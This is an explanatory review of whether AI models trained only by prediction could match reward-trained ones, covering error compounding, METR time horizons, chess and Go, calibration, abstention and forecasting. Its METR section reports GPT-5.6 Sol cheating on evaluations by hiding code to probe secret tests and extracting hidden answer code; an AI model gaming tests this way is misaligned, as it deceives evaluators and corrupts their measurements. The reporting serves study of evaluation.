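An agent can fail at a long task because it chooses the wrong steps or because it makes a mistake while carrying out the right ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that tests only how well a model carries out steps. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, and then named words from the list. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total should be 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair". The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

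When models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

Sinha and colleagues then named many words at once and measured how many a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Reasons before answering? | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
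| DeepSeek-V3 | No | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because DeepSeek-V3 isn't a prediction-only model and R1 could also write down its working. Just prompting the other models for a chain of thought significantly increased the number of steps they completed.

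The researchers also found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes. They edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models stayed more accurate after a long record of correct answers, but a record full of errors reduced their accuracy just as much.

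We would expect this from a good predictor of text. Suppose 90% of writers are careful and get 1% of steps wrong, and the rest are careless and get 20% wrong. After ten correct steps, the predicted chance of an error on the next step is 1.2%. If one of the ten steps was wrong, it is 5.7%, and if two were wrong, it is 18%, because the writer is then probably careless. When the predictor generates the steps itself, the same inference makes it more likely to make further errors after its own mistakes.

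Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may make a model aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that these models may ignore their earlier answers because their previous chains of thought are no longer in view. Removing the earlier record also reduced the problem in models that didn't think first, so ordinary scaffold code can partly fix it. Removing the record is harder when the agent needs it to know what it has already done.

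A Predictor that treats its own outputs as interventions should avoid the false inference, but nobody has reported testing this on a long task.

### What time horizons can show

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

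METR found in 2025 that AI models' time horizon was doubling about every seven months. It later estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. That growth is faster than the earlier trend, although both estimates are very uncertain.

The trend doesn't show how much of this growth came from rewards. If a model has the same chance of making a mistake in each minute of a task, and any mistake fails the task, then going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 11.3 hours means cutting the error rate from 0.43% per minute to 0.10%. Better text prediction might have halved the errors and reward training halved them again, or one of the two might have accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Companies changed both, along with the scaffolds, between models, and they didn't publish versions that would separate the effects.

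Another problem with the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is that the model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

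| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

How we count cheating can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose that in 20 attempts at long tasks, a model succeeds honestly six times, fails honestly six times and cheats eight times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

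None of the three methods reliably measures how well the model can do the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures skill at exploiting the test as well as at software. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and other evidence led it to believe that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

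Some of the long-task skill that people credit to reward training may therefore be skill at exploiting the scoring, especially if evaluators miss some of the cheating. A prediction-only agent that did the work honestly could look less capable than it is when compared with a model that exploits the scoring.

METR's results don't establish that rewards caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often it happens. Models can also learn to cheat by imitating runs that contain cheating. Singhal and colleagues removed runs in which an agent had found the solution in a project's history, and Song and colleagues blocked the commands that let an agent do this.

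### Comparisons still missing

No published experiment compares reward training of a large base model with many rounds of training the same model to imitate its own successful runs, using the same tasks and computation. Such a comparison would show whether agents need rewards or only more practice. No one has reported a large software agent that learned only from recordings of people or of agents that never had reward training.

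Existing tests are also short compared with the work companies want agents to do. Most of the successful runs Song and colleagues collected took 20 to 60 turns. Because errors compound, two agents with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified could perform very differently on a project that takes weeks.

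## Can a predictor discover what its training data does not contain?

The software agents' tasks resembled work that people had already recorded, but Bengio also wants Scientist AI to help scientists make new discoveries. A new theorem follows from axioms in the training data, so a system needs only enough computation to derive it. The data usually doesn't determine whether a new drug works, so someone has to run a trial.

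### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the best human writer. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, but the product comes first on the page, so the model has to factor it to predict the primes. Factoring is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

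Ordinary text contains similar cases. A scientist copies an experiment's results from an instrument, but a model reading the paper has to predict them. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict word by word, with no chance to revise. A model can therefore keep lowering its log loss well after it matches the people who wrote the text.

Some readers objected that the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of the loss a particular network will reach. For example, guessing a digit at random adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss, so a model that could factor would lower its total loss on a 100-digit prime factor by about 230. But training improves a model through small adjustments, and half of a factoring method may not lower the loss at all, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to the full method.

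A model may also have a skill that its writing doesn't show. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who plays a less capable person and makes that person's mistakes. Bengio's Predictor is meant to solve this problem by separating what people write from what is true.

### Outplaying the people in the data

A model trained only to imitate can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models solely to predict the written records of chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The models were never shown a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

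The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,500 should score about 95% against one rated 1,000. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass those players.

The improvement appeared only at low temperature, when a model nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose in some position players find the best move 40% of the time and play each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that samples from its predictions also finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that plays the most common move finds it every time.

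Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the low temperature is necessary. If k players contribute equally, the predictor with the lowest log loss is their average,

f(move | position) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(move | position).

Its expected score in a position is therefore the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. Choosing the most common move works like a majority vote, so it fails when the most common move is a mistake.

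The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of players rated up to 1,500 than in those of the groups with lower rating limits, which may be why the third model failed to improve on the players it learned from. They could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, so this explanation is tentative.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's average chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

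*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more ways a model can surpass its sources. The researchers trained the language model GPT-2 on text written by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. If many experts share a misconception, a vote among them fails, but the model can still do well if the experts write mostly about what they know.

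The other way is to combine knowledge. Suppose one expert knows which town a scientist was born in, and another knows which country the town is in. A model that has learned both facts might name the scientist's country of birth, although neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when a general rule for combining facts is simpler than a list of all the combinations.

Many scientific discoveries connect known results from different fields, so a model that combines what it knows could be valuable. But prediction training doesn't always teach a model to do this, as Yuan and colleagues found with functions that transform strings. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

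### Asking for more than people could do

To get work from a text predictor, a user describes a document that would contain the work, such as a solution to an open problem published in 2035. The predictor then has to infer who might have written it. Suppose it expects AI systems to write 10% of documents on the subject, and an AI is 20 times as likely as a person to write one this good. The probability that an AI wrote this document is

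(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.69.

The predictor will then mostly write what it expects an AI to write, and that AI might have harmful aims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore recommends asking only for work that some group of people could do. Its rough limit is what highly capable people could accomplish in, for example, five years under perfect conditions.

This limit applies to safe use rather than to what the model can do. It still allows a great deal, since five years of work by the world's best mathematicians could settle important problems. The paper expresses the hope that work below this limit will help researchers make more capable models safe.

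Scientist AI mostly avoids the problem because a user can ask whether a statement is true without asking who would write it. But a person or the Explainer still has to think of the statement.

### Learning from years of work

Some critics argue that imitation can copy what a person knows at one moment but not the process of learning. A mathematician who spends ten years developing a field, for example, forms concepts along the way that later ideas depend on. Suppose a network learns to predict the moves of a game-playing program as the program improves over a million updates. The network's parameters are fixed once training ends, so to continue the improvement, it would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what the program did by changing its own parameters.

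The critics propose a thought experiment in which developers train a model only on text from before the invention of linear algebra, then put a linear algebra textbook in the prompt and ask for new results. They expect the model to fail because each concept in the book depends on several others, and the model has to interpret them all again for every token it writes. Others reply that the model could write itself explanations that make the next step easier. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment, and whether the model would succeed may depend on how many new concepts a problem needs.

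The objection is much weaker if developers keep training the model. They can add its checked proofs and the results of new experiments to the data, then train the model again by prediction. Polu and colleagues' theorem prover improved by learning from its own checked proofs. A prediction-trained system can therefore build on its own work, as long as something checks that work between rounds.

### How Go and chess programs surpassed people

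Board-game programs can improve on what they learn from human games by training on their own. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in 2016. Its developers first trained a network to predict moves in human games. They then used reward training to improve a copy as it played against earlier versions of itself, and the copy won most of its games against the original.

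The developers also trained a network to predict the winner from positions in self-play games. AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. The imitation-trained network was better than the reward-trained copy at suggesting moves for this search, perhaps because it suggested a wider variety. Human games remained useful, but much of AlphaGo's ability to judge positions came from its own games.

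AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. Its developers called the method reinforcement learning, but its training updates resembled prediction. The program used its network to guide a search, then trained the network to predict the probabilities the search gave each move and who won the game. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 5%, and the search looked ahead and raised that to 60%. Training would push the network's probability towards 60%, which would make the next search better.

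In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict the chess engine Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. The network played the move with the highest predicted chance. It reached grandmaster level in fast games against people without looking ahead during play, though Stockfish with its full search remained stronger.

| System | What it learned from | How it surpassed the human players in its data, if at all | Prediction-only? |
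|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' chess models | Human games | Playing the most common move | Strict sense |
| AlphaGo's first network | Human games | It didn't clearly surpass them | Strict sense |
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | Game results and search | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | It had no human data | Close to the broad sense |
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess network | Stockfish's evaluations | Stockfish's search | Strict sense |

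Ruoss's network is good evidence that prediction is not limited to human skill, because the training data can come from a computation that is better than people. But something else had to produce the skill first, as with distillation from DeepSeek-R1. AlphaGo Zero developed its skill without a stronger teacher, using updates that a proponent of prediction might accept as prediction, but it needed millions of games and an exact rule for who had won.

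The rules of Go and chess let a computer generate as many correct records as it has time for. Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics. In medicine or physics, new correct records have to come from measurements.

### Choosing an experiment

Critics of Scientist AI argue that a system can't learn what causes what without acting on the world. Suppose people who take a certain supplement are healthier than people who don't. The supplement might improve their health, or healthy people might be more likely to take it. If both explanations predict the same survey results, more surveys won't show which is right, but a trial that assigns the supplement at random could.

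A predictor can learn about causes without running every trial itself, because its data can include the results of trials that other people have run. Knowing that causes come before their effects also rules out some explanations. The objection is strongest for questions that nobody has tested.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could help choose informative experiments. A standard way to compare them is expected information gain, which measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty on average. If θ is the unknown fact and o is the experiment's outcome, the gain is

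H(θ) − Σ P(o) H(θ | o),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two explanations with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Suppose the two explanations for the supplement start at 50% each, so the entropy is 1 bit. A large trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the supplement works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a positive result is then 45%. A positive result would raise the probability that the supplement works to 0.40/0.45, or 89%, and leave 0.50 bits of uncertainty. A negative result would lower it to 0.10/0.55, or 18%, and leave 0.68 bits. The expected gain is

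1 − (0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.68) ≈ 0.40 bits.

| Test | Positive if the supplement works | Positive if it doesn't | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another survey | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Small trial | 40% | 10% | 0.09 bits |
| Large trial | 80% | 10% | 0.40 bits |

The Predictor could estimate the probabilities, and a scaffold could do the rest of the calculation. The scaffold could also account for cost. If the large trial costs ten times as much as the small one, the small trial provides more information for the money. This procedure doesn't require rewarding the Predictor for how an experiment turns out.

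*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern, gives two reasons why people will still prefer agents. One is speed. If analysing results is 10% of a project's work, an AI that does it instantly makes the project only 10% shorter. Most of the remaining time can go to people running the experiments and approving each step, so organisations will want to automate that work too.

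Gwern's other reason is that choosing what to observe makes a system better at learning. Researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can stop early instead of continuing to a fixed size. Putting more measurements where the estimates are least certain can give gains of 50% or more over dividing them equally. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best system that only answers questions. That is true of ideal systems, but it doesn't show that training will find the best agent.

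Ranking experiments by information gain would give a predictor many of the benefits of choosing its own data. However, the simple version ranks each experiment only by its immediate gain. Building a new microscope answers no biological question by itself, so its immediate gain may be close to zero even if it makes a hundred later experiments possible. A scaffold could compare longer plans, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with each added step.

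Another problem is that the calculation includes only explanations someone has thought of. Suppose customers are healthier because the shops that sell the supplement also offer free health checks. After a negative trial, the system in the example would be 82% confident that healthy people simply choose the supplement, which is also wrong. Measuring information gain can't supply the missing explanation. Reward training may not supply it either, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that it didn't lead their model to a whole new method.

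### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics doesn't need new measurements, and AI systems have recently contributed to new results there.

Other claims have less evidence behind them so far. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Research*, the mathematician Gil Kalai says that OpenAI released papers on 24 November 2026 that settle several well-known problems. The page labels this account as reported rather than confirmed. One paper reportedly disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow between two corners of a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Another reportedly gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, a common method of finding the best plan under a set of limits. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many variables and limits there are, not on how large the numbers are.

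A proof can be correct without giving mathematicians a new idea to use elsewhere. The proof checker Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that it explains anything. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has called technology companies' AI proofs "toxic waste" because they lack understanding.

The Riemann proof shows that people working with a language model can prove a theorem whose proof wasn't in any training data. We can't tell what prediction training contributed, because no one has published an attempt by Claude's base model with the same tools, human help and computing budget. If the model also kept learning from rewards while it worked on the problem, as AlphaProof can, those rewards might have been essential to finding the proof. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so we don't know how often such attempts succeed even with reward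 training.

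## Which abilities would be lost first without reward training, and which would be kept?

Dropping reward training would probably hurt long autonomous work most and factual knowledge least. The ranking below is for a model trained only by prediction, in the broad sense, and on no text from reward-trained models.

| Rank | Ability | Why it is more or less at risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
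| 1 | Autonomous work over many hours | Errors compound, and an agent reaches situations that no record covers | Weak: the theory is good, but no experiment separates rewards from extra practice |
| 2 | Recovery from its own mistakes | Records of good work contain few repairs, and a predictor expects mistakes to follow mistakes | Moderate: tests on running totals and on repairing proofs |
| 3 | Being right at the first attempt | Rewards make correct answers common that a base model gives only occasionally | Strong: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and many similar comparisons |
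| 4 | Use of tools | Imitation works well, but the best records come from reward-trained agents | Moderate: several software agents, with few controlled comparisons |
| 5 | Discovery beyond the data | Rewards helped small models find shortcuts, though retraining on checked results can also build new skill | Weak: mostly puzzles and board games |
| 6 | Competition mathematics and short programs, with a checker and many attempts | Base models already solve many of these problems occasionally | Fairly strong, but from older models |
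| 7 | Formal proof | An exact checker lets a prover learn from its own proofs | Moderate: two before-and-after comparisons |
| 8 | Forecasting | Prediction training already aims at accurate probabilities | Weak: rewards gave modest gains, but not from a base model |
| 9 | Factual knowledge | Models learn most facts by predicting text | Moderate, but indirect |

Neighbouring rows could easily be in the wrong order. Tool use and first-attempt accuracy would be much less likely to be lost if the developer could train on text from reward-trained models, because models learn both well by imitation.

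### Checking and backtracking

To recover from a mistake, a model has to check its results and abandon approaches that aren't working. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked whether base models already have these habits. They gave two 3-billion-parameter base models, one Qwen and one Llama, the same reward training on Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

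Before any reward training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of these habits than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues then had Claude write Countdown solutions that showed the habits, and trained the small Llama model to imitate them before its reward training. After reward training, Llama did as well as Qwen, even when every solution it had imitated was wrong, as long as the solutions showed the habits. When it imitated meaningless filler of the same length instead, it stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

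Reward training strengthened the habits that were useful for the puzzle. When the imitated solutions contained checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards, reward training made the first two more common and the other two rarer. Gandhi and colleagues point out that rewards can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful attempts.

Suppose a model backtracks in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Backtracking then appears in 25% of its successes. If the model imitates its successes perfectly each round and the success rates stay the same, that share rises to 50% in the next round, then 75%, then 90%. A model that never backtracks stays at zero. This process is expert iteration, which is prediction-only training in the broad sense, so such training can also amplify a habit.

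Prediction training can teach a model to check its work and backtrack before reward training begins. Gandhi and colleagues found little of either habit in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. They selected documents that contained the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as worked problems, and continued Llama's prediction training on the rewritten text. After reward training, this version also matched the smaller Qwen model, while a version trained on documents without the habits improved little.

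All these gains appeared after reward training, so the experiments show that prediction can prepare a model for reward training, but not that prediction can replace it. There is less evidence on how models learn when to stop. Song and colleagues' software agent still had to learn this from rewards after imitating thousands of successful runs.

### Calibration

Reward training can also damage abilities that prediction training produces. One is calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. About 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that later training can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves.

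Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy when they answered in their own words. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are "Paris" in some form, the confidence is 70%. In over 650 experiments, base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

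This is because the log loss penalises overconfidence. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it's 70% confident, it can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, and prediction training tends to produce such simple improvements. But the model can do this only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

Base models became underconfident when they wrote a chain of thought for mathematics problems. On school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up far less than 100% of the sampled answers. A prediction-only model may therefore lose calibration, the match between how often it gives an answer and how often that answer is right, on problems that need long reasoning. Bengio's Predictor might avoid this by estimating a conclusion's probability directly, though Bengio and colleagues argue that confident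 errors vanish only as computation grows without limit.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from rewards:

- Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base and imitation-trained versions were better calibrated than a version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO).
- *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that imitation restored the calibration of a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell to 0.034.
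- *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that learning to follow instructions by imitation did significant damage, especially with poorly distributed synthetic data. Reinforcement learning on human preferences then added little.
- *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while calibration error rose by 13.1%.

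Avoiding rewards is therefore not enough to keep a model calibrated, because narrow imitation data can also harm calibration. Some of the damage is easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) largely fixed one reward-trained assistant's calibration by raising its temperature to 2.5, which spreads out its probabilities. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a reward-trained model's confidence was unreliable before it reasoned, but was the best signal for choosing among finished chains of thought.

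### Variety and accuracy as a model of the world

Training on human preferences can also make a model worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants built from them. The assistants were worse at predicting all kinds of text, including conversations like those they had trained on. Further prediction training on the same kinds of text didn't close the gap.

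The assistants' answers were also more alike than the base models' answers. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that overall variety was similar for both kinds of model. On average, one phrase of about ten words appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers to a prompt, almost twice the share for a base model. The assistants seemed to follow the same outline in each answer to a prompt and vary the text between the shared phrases.

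Li and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental. An agent carrying out a long plan benefits from narrowing its options because it needs to predict what it will do later, while a predictor has to represent everything that might happen. Li and colleagues propose combining an agent with a separate world model, much as Bengio would combine a scaffold with a Predictor. Training an agent to predict may also make it worse at acting, since Singhal and colleagues' software agent did worse after training to predict the computer's responses.

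These assistants are old and learned from human preferences, so the effect might differ in models that learn from checked answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The models' probabilities became more concentrated at each stage, first with imitation, then with DPO, and then with rewards for checked answers.

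### Saying "I don't know"

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer definitively. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. In the Tülu 3 series, the training stage that used rewards for checked answers made the model less likely to abstain.

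Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. They often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but gave a definite answer anyway. Both had learned to reason by imitation, so this isn't direct evidence against rewards. It suggests that a developer who trains a model on reasoning models' solutions instead of using rewards could still end up with an overconfident model.

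Prediction on ordinary text doesn't teach a model to abstain reliably either. After imitation and DPO, Tülu 3 abstained more often than its base model on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference, whereas *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better.

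A prediction-only system could use its scaffold to determine whether to answer. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, the scaffold should answer only when the probability of being right is above 75%. The system then needs accurate probabilities, but not a habit of saying "I don't know".

### Rewards that favour accurate probabilities

Developers can also change the reward by using a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest when a forecaster states the true probability. Two examples are the log loss and the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

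Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence q that the answer was right. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. The reward therefore favours both accuracy and calibrated confidence.

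The Brier score alone would not work as a reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss can cause the same problem, even when correct answers are also rewarded. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 for log loss, or −0.19, while the absurd answer would get 0. This can't happen in text prediction, because the model doesn't choose which text it has to predict.

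Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the passages so that the model would often be uncertain.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
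| The same, plus a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary reward training, the calibration error was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests. The model was wrong 37% and 46% of the time, so it would have had the same calibration error if it had always stated 100% confidence. The base model was also badly overconfident when it had to state its confidence. So the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured by asking the same question repeatedly doesn't mean that a base model can report its own uncertainty.

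The judge in the third row is a separate network trained with ordinary log loss to predict whether the reward-trained model's answers were right. It achieved most of the improvement in calibration, which is encouraging for Bengio's plan to have a Predictor check an agent's work, but it requires running a second large model.

In these results, a suitable reward improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, which makes the contrast between rewards and prediction less clear. Other researchers have since tried variations. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct attempts for agreeing with other attempts and wrong ones for disagreeing.

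### Forecasting

Forecasting is the task closest to what Scientist AI is designed to do. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, wrote a chain of thought and gave a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier score. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions, where always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

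| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reward training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after reward training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training with rewards improved the model's forecasts, but the market's were still much better. The starting model had also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would forecast without any influence from rewards.

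A proper scoring rule can fail if the training algorithm distorts it, as GRPO can when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 90% scores better by 0.19, so 90% is better on average. But with only two forecasts, GRPO turns any difference in score into advantages of +1 and −1, so training favours 100% nine times out of ten.

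Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division.

Later systems also learn to look for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches the web before it forecasts. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is tiny, and on the usual scale both scores are slightly worse than always answering 50%. The result is better evidence of low cost than of forecasting skill, since the model cost about 5% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.5.

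Rewarding forecasts on settled questions is consistent with Bengio's rule of consequence invariance, as is rewarding mathematics answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead rewards a model for forecasts on questions that are still open when it answers. If people acted on those forecasts, the training would break the rule, even though it rewards accurate prediction.
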